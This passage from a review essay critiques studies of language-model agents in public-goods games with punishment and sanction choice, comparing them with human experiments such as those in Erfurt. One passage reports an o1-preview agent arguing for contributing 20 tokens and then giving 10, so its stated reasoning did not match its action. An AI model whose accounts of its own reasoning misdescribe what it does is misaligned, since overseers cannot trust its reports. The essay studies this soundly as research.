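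Teo closes Appendix B with two caveats. First, the targeting slope changes direction between model sizes and varies substantially with the wording, so Teo treats it as a secondary observation that needs replication. Second, the program that reads the replies recorded zero punishment when it couldn't find a number, so the reported amounts are lower bounds. Teo expects this to matter little for the slopes and correlations, which seems too optimistic. If 40% of replies failed at random, the measured slope would shrink by 40%, and if failures were more common for some patterns of contributions than for others, the slope could be wrong in either direction. If the game also used those zeros, it never applied some of the punishment that models tried to assign.

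### Four names for the same sanction

A model might contribute less under punishment because the word "punishment" is hostile. Teo tested this by giving the sanction four names while keeping its price and damage the same. The figures below are final-round contributions at the four sizes tested.

| Model size | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
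| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

The word "punishment" did not consistently lower contributions. Of the four wordings, it produced the highest contributions at 1.5B, 14B and 32B, and the lowest at 7B. The "deduction" column matches the punishment arm of the main comparison, so the headline effects are for that wording. Herrmann and colleagues also used deduction points with their human players.

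Teo infers from the lack of any consistent order that the economic cost of the sanction, not its name, lowers contributions. But the name matters a good deal in this table, even if the effects don't line up from mild names to harsh ones. At 14B, the punishment effect is −1.8 tokens under "punishment" and −6.6 under "points". At 7B, it is −3.0 under "punishment" and +0.5 under "fee". At 7B, 14B and 32B, the spread between the four names is larger than the effect in the main comparison.

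That is strange, because the name appears only in the punishment prompt. It can affect contributions only by changing how much players punish, and only if the loss shows up in their earnings. Perhaps "assign points" sounds like giving a reward, so players assign more. The differences may also be mostly noise, and if so, effects of 2 tokens in the main comparison could be noise too. Still, 15 of the 16 sanction figures are below the corresponding no-sanction figure, which is evidence of a real, if modest, fall. The 16 comparisons share four baselines, so they are weaker evidence than 16 separate tests.

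### Contributions that do not decline

People's contributions in the no-punishment data fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose on average at every size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round. They fell in only a few combinations of settings, all using the 3B model with the competitive cover story, and the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens a round. Bin Tareaf also found a decline in only one of eleven models, so the pattern isn't peculiar to Qwen 2.5.

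To measure conditional cooperation, Teo told the models what the others contributed, using eleven amounts from 0 to 20 with twenty repetitions of each, and took the slope of the models' answers. A slope of 1 means the model gives one more token for each additional token the others give. Depending on temperature, the slope was 0.12 to 0.23 at 1.5B, 0.25 to 0.34 at 7B and 0.47 to 0.70 at 32B. Based on the standard errors Teo reports, the 32B slope is clearly higher than the 1.5B slope at most temperatures, but the 7B slopes, with errors of 0.16 to 0.18, are not reliably different from zero or from the 32B slopes.

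Teo compares the slopes with a human range of 0.5 to 0.7, which the largest model roughly reaches, but that range describes only conditional cooperators. In Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr's *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, about half of the participants were conditional cooperators and about a third were complete free riders, whose slope is zero. A 32B model with a slope of 0.6 resembles one common type of person, and a group of four copies of it has no free riders to lower its contributions.

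From the combination of a human-like slope and flat contributions, Teo concludes that the model has a rule for responding to others but does not update it during play. There is a simpler possibility. Suppose each player gives $c + b\bar{g}$, where $\bar{g}$ is the average the others gave in the previous round, $b$ is the slope and $c$ is what the player gives when the others give nothing. With $b$ below 1, contributions move towards a resting level

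$$g^* = \frac{c}{1-b}$$

and stay there. With a slope of 0.57, the 32B model's value at a temperature of 0.7, and a $c$ of 3.4 tokens, the resting level is about 8, which is where the 32B groups ended. A group that starts near 8 stays near 8 even though every player revises its contribution each round. Flat contributions are what this kind of updating would produce.

Fischbacher and Gächter give a further reason to doubt the inference. They measured participants' beliefs and contributions, and found that each belief was a weighted average of the previous belief and what the others had just given. Beliefs fell because contributions fell, not the other way round. The models may update their beliefs well but lack people's preference for giving slightly less than others. A cleaner test would show the model an invented history in which the others' contributions suddenly drop to 2 tokens, and check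 whether its own contributions also fall. Teo's materials include a prompt that asks the model to predict the others' next contributions, which would help distinguish a failure to update beliefs from a failure to act on them.

### When the model knows which round is last

Teo's comparison of two versions of the game gives stronger evidence that the models don't reason through it. The finite version lasts ten rounds, while the indefinite version continues after each round with probability 0.8. Models smaller than 32B, and base models at every size, gave about the same in both. The instruction-trained 32B model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens in the indefinite version, depending on temperature.

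Theory predicts a difference in this direction. Take four players who all contribute everything until somebody fails to, and then never contribute again. A player who keeps its 20 tokens gains 12 this round and loses 12 in every later round, since it earns 20 instead of 32. If the game continues with probability $\delta$, the expected number of later rounds is $\delta/(1-\delta)$, so contributing pays if

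$$12 \cdot \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 12, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge 0.5$$

When the chance of another round is 0.8, players can expect four more rounds, and a selfish player could sensibly contribute everything. In the ten-round game, a selfish player among other selfish players contributes nothing. The 32B model contributed more in the 0.8 game than in the ten-round game, but only by about a tenth to a sixth of the endowment.

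The two versions also differ in length. The indefinite game lasts five rounds on average, half as long as the finite one. This difference doesn't explain the finding, because a model that gave more when it expected more rounds would have given more in the finite game. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) avoids this confound in the prisoner's dilemma by matching the fixed game's length to the indefinite game's average. For instance, it pairs a continuation probability of 0.75 with a fixed game of four rounds.

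If the 32B model contributed because of future rounds, it should stop contributing in the last one. Teo added the sentence "This is the final round" to the prompt, and the model still gave its usual amount at every temperature but one. Teo reports that this exception did not replicate. People typically reduce their contributions in the last round. However, the printed example puts the sentence after a history of only two rounds, in a game that the same prompt describes as ten rounds long. If the model received the prompt in that form, the contradiction may explain why the sentence had so little effect.

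If a model doesn't defect in the last round, that is evidence against its having contributed strategically, since strategic contributions serve no purpose when nobody can respond to them. It doesn't show that the model is incapable of strategic reasoning, because a conditional cooperator that expects the others to keep giving would also keep giving.

Newer models do respond to the last round, though in very different ways. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models from seven developers through repeated games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds, stayed above 54% through round nine and dropped to 0% in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. Teo accepts that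 models larger than Qwen 2.5 may be capable of backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro's play shows at most the first step of backward induction, since the full argument would have it defect from round one.

Models from different companies also respond differently when a game is likely to end sooner. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a 75% chance that the game would end after each round made Google's Gemini defect unconditionally and OpenAI's model cooperate unconditionally. An effect of expected game length in one Qwen model is therefore weak evidence about language models generally.

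### Does the model retrieve a fixed level of play?

Teo explains all of this with level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player chooses naively, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and so on. The theory fits guessing games well. In Teo's other experiment, each of 18 players guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess 50, level-1 players guess 33.3 and level-2 players guess 22.2. Teo proposes that a model recognises the category of game, retrieves the level that its training associates with that category, and plays at that level throughout without working anything out.

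The public-goods game is poorly suited to measuring levels of reasoning. Keeping everything is the best response to any contributions by the others, so a selfish player gives 0 whether it reasons at level 1, 2 or 10. Teo uses the conditional-cooperation slope as a stand-in for depth, but a player who reasons perfectly and cares only about its own tokens has a slope of zero, as does a player who ignores the others. A rising slope shows that larger models take more account of what others give, but not whether they think further ahead. Even in the guessing game, depth does not keep rising with size. The largest model, at 32B, guesses 44.44 at every temperature, which is further from the equilibrium than a level-1 guess.

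The idea of retrieval has also changed since Teo's earlier theoretical paper. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argued that models facing a well-known game reproduce the textbook solution from their training text, without people's systematic departures from it. In a ten-round public-goods game, that solution is to contribute nothing, but all six Qwen models still gave between 8 and 16 tokens in the final round. The later version, in which the model retrieves whatever contribution level goes with the category, fits these results but would also have fit many others.

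Two findings do suggest that these models respond to something other than payoffs. First, instruction-tuned versions open with higher contributions than base versions, and this was the largest effect on opening contributions of any setting Teo varied. Teo suggests that the training adds a cooperative default. Second, the competitive cover story had no significant effect on average, although it included an instruction to maximise one's own earnings. Larger models gave less under it than under the cooperative story, but smaller ones gave more, apparently because they failed to connect a selfish goal with the choice that serves it. By contrast, in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a sentence about taking the most credits almost eliminated contributions.

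The experiment never varies the return or the strength of punishment, so it can't distinguish a model repeating a habit from one computing its best response. Fischbacher and Gächter did not start the game until every participant had correctly answered ten questions about it and its incentives. Teo's prompts contain no comparable check, so a contribution of 8 tokens from the 32B model could reflect either a cooperative default or a failure to work out that keeping the tokens earns more.

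## Twelve open-weight models compared with human results

Teo tested a single model family, so the small falls under punishment could be specific to Qwen 2.5. Bin Tareaf's August 2026 preprint, also single-authored, tests twelve models from six developers. Its benchmark, SILICA, runs groups of agents through several classic experiments and compares the results with published human figures. All twelve models have open weights and run on one consumer graphics card. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and Bin Tareaf accepts that the results don't show how frontier models behave.

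In SILICA's public-goods game, copies of one model play ten rounds together. Each agent has a short persona and sees a history of earlier play, and Bin Tareaf records contributions as a fraction of the endowment. The standard version has no punishment, and eleven of the twelve models played it 30 times each. The twelfth, a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and the only reasoning model in the study, completed only one public-goods run, so the comparison with people covers the other eleven.

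### Testing whether a model matches people

An ordinary significance test looks for evidence of a difference. A study with few or noisy runs may find none, which can look like agreement. Bin Tareaf instead uses an equivalence test, which a model passes only if the data rule out a large difference. The condition is

$$CI_{90\%}(\bar{y} - \theta_H) \subseteq [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the model's mean contribution, $\theta_H$ is the human figure and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference that still counts as a match. The whole 90% confidence interval for the difference has to fit inside the margin. For public-goods contributions the margin is 0.10 of the endowment, and the human figures are 0.50 in round 1 and 0.15 in round 10. The interval for a model's mean must therefore lie between 0.40 and 0.60 in round 1, and between 0.05 and 0.25 in round 10.

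Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave an average of 0.55 in round 1, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs. With 30 runs the standard error is about 0.018, so the 90% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.58 and the model passes. With only five runs and the same mean and spread, the interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.65 and the model would fail. In round 10 it gave 0.97, far above the upper limit of 0.25.

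The test compares only averages, so a program that always gave half its endowment would pass in round 1. Qwen3-14B and Qwen1.5-7B did nearly that, both giving 0.50 with no variation between runs to two decimal places.

The test is meaningful only if Bin Tareaf chose the margin before seeing the data, since a wide enough margin lets any model pass. Bin Tareaf publicly deposited the design and analysis plan at 07:02 UTC on 15 August 2026, about three hours before the first recorded run. The plan fixed the margins and main outcomes, but not the three-level scale Bin Tareaf later used to grade the findings. The deposit was never converted into a frozen registration. The timestamp is good evidence that Bin Tareaf did not fit the margins to the recorded results, though it can't rule out earlier trial runs. Nobody else checked the analysis code.

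### Contributions without punishment

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | Largest possible rise in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
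| Phi-3-mini | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Eight of the eleven models match human contributions in round 1, but none does in round 10. Seven give more at the end than at the start, three stay exactly at their starting level, and only Qwen3-32B declines. Its decline still differs from the human one, because it starts at the level where people finish and then drops to zero.

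Groups of people also differ from one another much more than groups of copies of the same model do. Nielsen and Pfattheicher (2024), in *Separating individual and group-level cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, analysed ten datasets covering 4,556 people in 1,003 groups. The share of variation in contributions that lies between groups rather than between individuals rises over the early rounds and levels off around the fifth, typically between 20% and 50%. In SILICA, the standard deviation of final contributions across runs of the same model never exceeds 0.10, and for four of the eleven models it rounds to 0.00.

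Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Within the Qwen3 family, final contributions fall from the full endowment at 4B and 8B to zero at 32B, while in Qwen 2.5 they are higher at 14B than at 7B. Teo ran the same two sizes of Qwen 2.5 in a similar game and found the opposite order. Differences in prompts and settings were apparently enough to reverse the ranking.

### Contributions with punishment

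Bin Tareaf cites the paper by Nielsen and Pfattheicher for the claim that punishment raises people's contributions, but lists the paper under other researchers' names, despite stating that every reference was checked against its source. The paper is also an odd choice for this claim because its subject is variation between groups. The claim itself is well supported. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions across 360 versions of the game. Punishment consistently raised contributions, though its effect on earnings varied widely.

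The models' final contributions were lower with punishment than without it in four of the nine comparisons that Bin Tareaf could compute. The largest drop was 0.53 of the endowment, more than four times Teo's largest. Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B cannot have produced that drop, because they gave less than 0.53 without punishment.

The agents used punishment freely. In the median model, somebody bought punishment in 97% of runs, but one point anywhere in a run is enough to count. If a group has four players and ten rounds, there are 40 occasions to punish, and a chance of about 8% on each would produce the same figure. The amount spent is a better measure, and its median was 2.5 points per agent per round. Under the 1-to-3 rule, an agent pays 2.5 tokens to send 2.5 points. Since every point goes to someone in the group, the average agent also loses 7.5 tokens to the others' points.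 The total loss of 10 tokens a round is close to the 12 that each player gains in the usual game when the whole group moves from giving nothing to giving everything.

Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never bought punishment in any run, and they are the only two whose contributions did not change at all.

Four models give at least 0.97 of their endowment by round 10 without punishment, so punishment could hardly raise their contributions. The human final-round effect that Teo gives equals about 0.60 of the endowment, and Qwen3-32B is the only model in SILICA with room for a rise that large. Bin Tareaf's written results discuss only the falls. But if Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B were the only models that did not change, Qwen3-32B must have risen, since it started at zero, and Qwen3-4B must have fallen at least slightly, since it was already giving everything. A rise of a few hundredths in Qwen3-32B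 would mean little. A rise to half the endowment would be close to the human response, in the only model with room to show it, and would make it misleading to say in general that punishment lowers models' contributions.

### Does punishing more cause contributions to fall further?

Models that spent more on punishment also had larger falls in contributions. The rank correlation between spending and change in contributions is −0.84, where −1 would mean the two rankings are exactly reversed. Bin Tareaf takes this as a sign that the agents understand that punishment is available and use it, but that their groups respond to being punished in the opposite way from people.

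The correlation covers eleven models but the comparison of contributions covers only nine, probably because Bin Tareaf's rules for the tests leave out any model whose values are constant across both arms. Qwen3-14B gave 0.50 and Qwen3-8B gave 1.00 both with and without punishment, so there is no difference to test. Both can still be included in the correlation as models with no spending and no change. Contributions fell in four of the eleven models when these two are counted. The standard formula for rank correlations still gives about −0.7 or stronger for the other nine.

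However, a correlation across models can't establish that punishment caused the falls, because nobody assigned the models different amounts of punishment. Seven of the eleven are Qwen models from Alibaba, so they are not eleven independent cases, and the reported p-value of 0.001 overstates the evidence.

Falling contributions could also have caused the punishment, rather than the reverse. If models punish low contributors, as people did in the 1996 experiment, a fall that began for some other reason would lead to more punishment, and the models whose contributions fell most would punish most. Bin Tareaf's main results give the number of punishment points but not who received them. Giving less would be a sensible response if the points went to generous agents, but if they went to free riders, the agents were ignoring an incentive to give more.

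The second stage may also disturb the agents' play, and almost any disturbance would lower the contributions of models that give nearly everything without punishment. An agent that chose its contribution at random would give half its endowment on average. A model that normally gives 0.99 would then fall by about 0.49, close to the largest fall in the study, while Qwen3-32B would rise from zero. Models that become erratic might also punish erratically, which would produce the correlation even if punishment itself had no effect.

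The results from the two models that never punished are consistent with punishment causing the falls in contributions, since an unused punishment stage should have no effect. But they are also consistent with some models being rigid and others not. The transcripts Bin Tareaf has released allow a better test. If punishment causes the falls, contributions should match the no-punishment arm in round 1 and drop after agents lose tokens. A new experiment could also replace the agents' own punishment with a fixed schedule, so that every model receives the same punishment points at the same times.

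Even light punishment can raise models' contributions. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a five-round game in which agents' average contributions, as fractions of the endowment, fell from 0.46 to 0 without punishment. With punishment, they started at 0.49, rose to 0.56 in round 2 after the initial punishment, and stayed there although nobody punished again. The threat alone did little in that run, since first-round contributions were nearly the same in both conditions. These figures come from one run, but agents used punishment in all the repeated runs, and final contributions were always higher with it.

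*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports a larger effect in a model trained by reinforcement learning on a reward shared by a group. With a punishment stage, a small version of the model gave 94–97% of its endowment throughout training. Without one, it gave 81% at training step 100, 31% at step 150 and 50–53% by the end. The punishment effect therefore grew from roughly 15 percentage points to over 60 and then shrank, almost entirely because giving changed in the games without punishment. Together, the two results show that not all language models give less when punishment is possible, but they do not refute Bin Tareaf's result, which concerns other models in another setup.

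### Changing the prompt without changing the game

SILICA also tests whether its results hold when the prompt changes. Some changes present the same information differently, such as putting the persona in a table instead of a sentence, renaming the agents, or reordering the available actions. Others change what the agents know or how they decide, such as giving them a selfish persona, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or altering the group size or memory length.

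Changes in content had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes in presentation in only 8 of 71. It is reasonable for models to respond to content, since a person told to be selfish would also play differently, but their responses to presentation are harder to justify, and some were very large. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40.

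A contribution to a common pool is a number, so that test has no obvious counterpart in the public-goods game. The persona's layout does matter there, since putting the same information in a table raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 0.21 of the endowment. That increase is twice the maximum difference from human results that Bin Tareaf counts as a match, and two fifths of the largest drop in contributions under punishment.

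Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 99 points, from complete cooperation to almost none. A selfish persona eliminated cooperation in the same model and in Gemma 2. Qwen3-8B is also one of the two models that gave the same amount with and without punishment, and it contributed everything in both cases. This constant giving may reflect how it answers without reasoning first. If step-by-step reasoning also stopped it from contributing when nobody can punish, the experiment could show whether punishment raises its contributions.

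### Telling a remembered result from a calculated one

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The PIMMUR Principles* that frontier models correctly identified the underlying social experiment in 47.6% of cases. Whether Bin Tareaf's models could name the experiment did not predict how they behaved in any of the games. Changing the payoffs is therefore a better test than asking models to name the experiment.

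In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer earns 40 points. A payoff maximiser and a responder who remembers how people usually play would both reject offers below 30, so only offers between 30 and 40 can show whether a model is calculating or remembering. In the original design, each model played against copies of itself, and seven of the nine models never received an offer in that range because their copies didn't make one. Bin Tareaf then presented every model with the same fixed schedule of offers.

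Bin Tareaf judged that only the R1 model put its cutoff where the payoffs required. It rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-14B raised its cutoff from 25 to 33, and Qwen2.5-7B from 33 to 40. Bin Tareaf counts both as falling short, which seems too strict for Qwen2.5-7B, because accepting and rejecting pay the same at an offer of 40. Qwen2.5-14B moved its cutoff in the wrong direction, from 33 to 10. Mistral also lowered its cutoff, from 50 to 45, but this brought it closer to the most profitable one. Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers across both versions, including offers of 10 when rejecting would have paid 40.

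Qwen3-8B's behaviour here resembles its play in the public-goods game, where it contributes everything whether or not anyone can punish. Its behaviour here cannot be memorised from human play, because people reject low offers, and it does not follow the payoffs either. The R1 result is more encouraging about reasoning models, but it comes from one small model that has no usable public-goods results.

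In another altered game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always earns more points, Qwen3-32B never defected in rounds one to nine but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is common in ordinary versions of the game, but here it only lost the model points. If a similar habit affects the public-goods game, it would lower final contributions both with and without punishment. Bin Tareaf used final contributions to measure the effect of punishment, so the habit could hide a positive effect in earlier rounds. Comparing contributions in every round would avoid that problem.

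Bin Tareaf at first misinterpreted the results of a game about agreeing on a name. Several models agreed almost at once, and Bin Tareaf concluded that they were retrieving a convention instead of negotiating one. But every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order, and the program replaced unreadable replies with the first name. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, five of these models still settled on the same name but needed 75 to 129 interactions. The program could detect agreement after 50 at the earliest. Bin Tareaf found the mistake by reading transcripts, and the explanation for the falls under punishment should be checked the same way.

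None of these checks was part of the punishment comparison. Bin Tareaf tests punishment separately and reports no results that combine it with reordered options, different personas or step-by-step reasoning. The altered payoffs and the fixed schedule of offers belong to other games. Bin Tareaf grades the punishment finding as exploratory, the lowest grade, which requires only that a result hold for at least one model in the standard setup. Liu and colleagues did vary the wording of a game with punishment, across 268 configurations, but they kept the punishment stage in all of them. Their experiment shows how wording changes contributions when punishment is possible, while SILICA's prompt changes show how it changes them when punishment is not possible. Testing whether wording changes the effect of punishment would require running each wording with and without punishment.

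## Letting agents choose between a group with sanctions and a group without

Teo and Bin Tareaf decided in advance whether their agents could punish one another. In another kind of experiment, players choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. Their choices show whether they want enforcement and will pay for it. But letting players choose also makes the effect of enforcement harder to measure, because those who join a sanctioning group may already differ from those who stay out.

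### How people came to prefer sanctions

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published the human version in 2006, and Gürerk's *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007) describes it in detail. In the experiment, 84 students at the University of Erfurt, divided into seven populations of 12, played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every student chose the sanctioning group or the sanction-free group. Those who had made the same choice then played a public-goods game together, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6.

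After contributing, all students received another 20 tokens. Students in the sanction-free group kept them, while those in the sanctioning group could keep them or spend them on other members. Each token spent either added 1 token to another member's earnings or removed 3. A student earned 52 tokens in a round if everyone in the group contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed anything.

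Only 36.9% of students chose the sanctioning group in the first round. They contributed an average of 12.7 tokens, compared with 7.3 in the sanction-free group. But they earned less, 38.1 tokens compared with 44.4. Free riders had even more reason to avoid sanctions, because they earned 30.2 tokens in the sanctioning group and 49.7 in the other.

This changed because about 13% of students joined the sanctioning group in round one, gave at least 15 tokens and punished low contributors at their own expense. From round five, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders outside it, and the other students moved over. In the last round, 92.9% chose the sanctioning group. Over the whole game, contributions averaged 18.3 tokens in the sanctioning group and 2.9 in the sanction-free group.

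When students switched to the sanctioning group, 80.3% immediately raised their contribution, and 27.1% went from giving nothing to giving everything. Self-interest can explain these increases, because contributing averted punishment, but not why 62.9% of the students also started punishing immediately, instead of leaving it to others as second-order free riders.

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. Five met all the preset criteria. In Oxford, only 63.9% of participants ended up in the sanctioning group, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more in the last round than participants in the other group. The initial reluctance to join did not replicate, since 53% to 69% of participants in each laboratory chose sanctions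 in the first round.

Participants can join a sanctioning group without contributing fully to it. In Valencia, 91.7% of participants had chosen the group with sanctions by the last round, but its members contributed only 10.7 of their 20 tokens on average.

### Seven copies of one model

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the same choice to groups of seven agents, all running the same model, for 15 rounds. The endowments, the multiplier and the prices of rewards and punishments matched the Erfurt experiment. Each agent saw its own decisions and reasons from the last five rounds, along with anonymous records of what the others had done. The program reshuffled the agents' identifying numbers every round, so no agent could track another from round to round.

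The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers ran them between January and March 2025. Four are conventional models, and the rest are early reasoning models from OpenAI. Most results average five runs, but the researchers ran o1-preview and o3-mini-high only once each because they cost so much.

| Player | Mean contribution | Chose sanctions | Gave 15 tokens or more | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
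|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 92.2% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 83.4% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 76.6% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 53.0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini-high | 12.57 | 70.5% | 65.7% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini-medium | 11.07 | 100% | 10.7% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini-low | 9.28 | 42.9% | 0% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 43.8% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
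| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 24.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| People in Erfurt | 18.3 (sanctioning group only) | 92.9% (last round) | – | – | 1.66 |

All four conventional models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Their contributions rose over the game, while o1-mini's fell towards zero. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini kept contributing about half the endowment, and o1-preview and o3-mini-high switched back and forth between contributing and withholding.

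Two of the human figures are not directly comparable with the models' figures. The 18.3 tokens covers only people in the sanctioning group, and the 92.9% covers only the last round. In the first round, the Erfurt students across both groups gave about 9.3 tokens. Comparing Llama with people in the sanctioning group is still reasonable, because Llama almost never chose the other group.

Nearly all the Llama agents chose the sanctioning group from the start. Over five runs, the 35 agents made 525 choices between the groups, and only two were for the sanction-free group, so at least 33 agents must have chosen sanctions in round one, before seeing any results. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues liken this preference to people's near-total migration to the sanctioning group, but hardly any Llama agents migrated, while the students in Erfurt needed several rounds of watching what each group earned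 before nearly all of them joined it. One Llama agent explained in the first round that sanctions could deter free riding. It could have worked this out from the rules, or its training text could have included the finding.

An agent running o1-mini began with much the same argument. It joined the sanctioning group to encourage others and contributed 10 tokens. It later reported that punishment had left it with about −10.71 tokens for the round. It had kept 10 tokens and received 20 more for sanctioning, which gave it at least 30, so even if it spent all 20 on sanctions, the others must have sent it at least eight punishment points. It also described the others as giving about 10 tokens, so they apparently punished an agent that had contributed about as much as they had.

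The agent left in round two and contributed nothing, explaining that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". That reasoning is correct for a group without enforcement, and leaving was also sensible because contributing half its endowment had not protected it from punishment. In Erfurt, enough students kept contributing and punishing through the costly early rounds to make the sanctioning group profitable, but the o1-mini groups never gained enough agents who did the same.

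The o3-mini-medium agents always chose the group with sanctions, but contributed only 11.07 tokens on average, much like the participants in Valencia. One agent gave exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds and argued that matching the group would avoid sanctions. Sanctions encourage higher contributions only if the group expects them, because a payoff maximiser has no reason to give 20 tokens if nobody punishes it for giving 10.

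### Contributions in each group

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report each model's average contribution only for the two groups combined, so the averages can't show whether a model gives more where others can punish it. Their appendix on group choice gives the number of agents that chose sanctions, and the robustness tests again report overall contributions.

For GPT-4o-mini, the published percentages narrow the possibilities a good deal. It made 525 choices, of which 309 were for the sanctioning group and 216 for the sanction-free group. It gave 15 tokens or more 438 times and never gave 5 or fewer, so it gave between 6 and 14 tokens the other 87 times. Even if all 87 of these middling contributions came in the sanction-free group, the remaining 129 contributions there were at least 15 tokens. The lowest possible average in the sanction-free group is therefore

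$$\frac{129 \times 15 + 87 \times 6}{216} \approx 11.4$$

The sanctioning group would then have to average about 17.3 tokens to produce the overall mean of 14.88. The groups therefore differed by at most about 6 tokens, compared with 15.4 in Erfurt. GPT-4o-mini kept giving substantial amounts where nobody could punish it, which is closer to unconditional than to strategic contribution.

The same method reveals almost nothing about o1-mini. Its published averages are consistent both with contributing an average of 18 tokens under sanctions and almost none without them, and with higher contributions in the sanction-free group. Its stated reasons suggest that it might contribute under a credible threat, but the averages neither support nor contradict this.

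The o3-mini-high results look more like strategic contribution. In the model's single run, agents chose the sanction-free group 31 times out of 105 and gave 5 tokens or fewer 31 times. If these were the same 31 occasions, agents gave an average of at least 15.7 tokens with sanctions and at most 5 without. But the matching counts could be a coincidence, and other runs might have gone differently.

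One o1-preview agent argued for giving different amounts in the two groups. It reasoned that contributing in the sanction-free group would only reduce its payoff, while a full contribution in the sanctioning group would earn rewards from the other members. It was therefore responding more to the prospect of reward than to the threat of punishment. In a later round, however, the agent argued for giving 20 tokens and then gave 10, so its stated reasons are not a reliable guide to its actions.

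### Why the choice of group confuses the result

The agents chose their own groups, so the difference between the groups' average contributions would not measure the effect of punishment, even if the averages were exact. An agent that has already decided to cooperate may join the sanctioning group for that reason, while one that has decided to free ride stays away. Contributions would then be higher in the sanctioning group even if the sanctions changed nobody's behaviour.

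Comparing the same agent before and after it moves removes fixed differences between agents. But an agent may change groups because it has already changed its mind about cooperating, so a change in its behavior after the move may not be an effect of the new group. The same problem applies to the Erfurt students who went from giving nothing to giving everything, since they also chose when to move.

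Group size is another confound. An agent gets back 1.6 divided by the number of group members for each token it contributes, so it loses much less by contributing in a small group.

| Members in the group | Return on one token | Cost of contributing all 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | None (a gain of 12.0) |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 15.4 |

In the version with language models, an agent alone in either group could profit from contributing, even though nobody else would benefit. Gürerk and his colleagues had prevented this in their experiment with students, where a student alone in a group made no decisions and received a fixed 40 tokens. In round 14, an o1-preview agent calculated that if it was alone in the sanctioning group, contributing 20 tokens would bring its total to 52. Its contribution would count as cooperation in a group with sanctions, although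 nobody could have sanctioned it.

This loophole can't explain all of GPT-4o-mini's high contributions in the sanction-free group. Its five runs had 75 rounds in total, and at most one agent per round could have been alone in that group. So at least 54 of the 129 or more high contributions there must have come from agents who shared the group with others.

Less extreme differences in group size could still matter. On average, about two o1-mini agents chose sanctions each round and five did not. Contributing everything costs an agent 4 tokens in a group of two and 13.6 in a group of five, so higher contributions in the smaller group could reflect the lower cost, the threat of sanctions, or both. Group size also affects the strength of the threat, since canceling the gain from free riding takes two punishment points in a pair and six in a group of seven.

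Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested robustness by changing the payoffs for Llama and o1-mini, with one run for each change. When a punishment point removed 1 token instead of 3, Llama gave 18.80 tokens, almost the same as before. Six other agents with 20 tokens each could still remove 120 tokens from a free rider, so this result doesn't show that Llama ignores punishment. Raising the price of a point to 3 tokens also made little difference to Llama.

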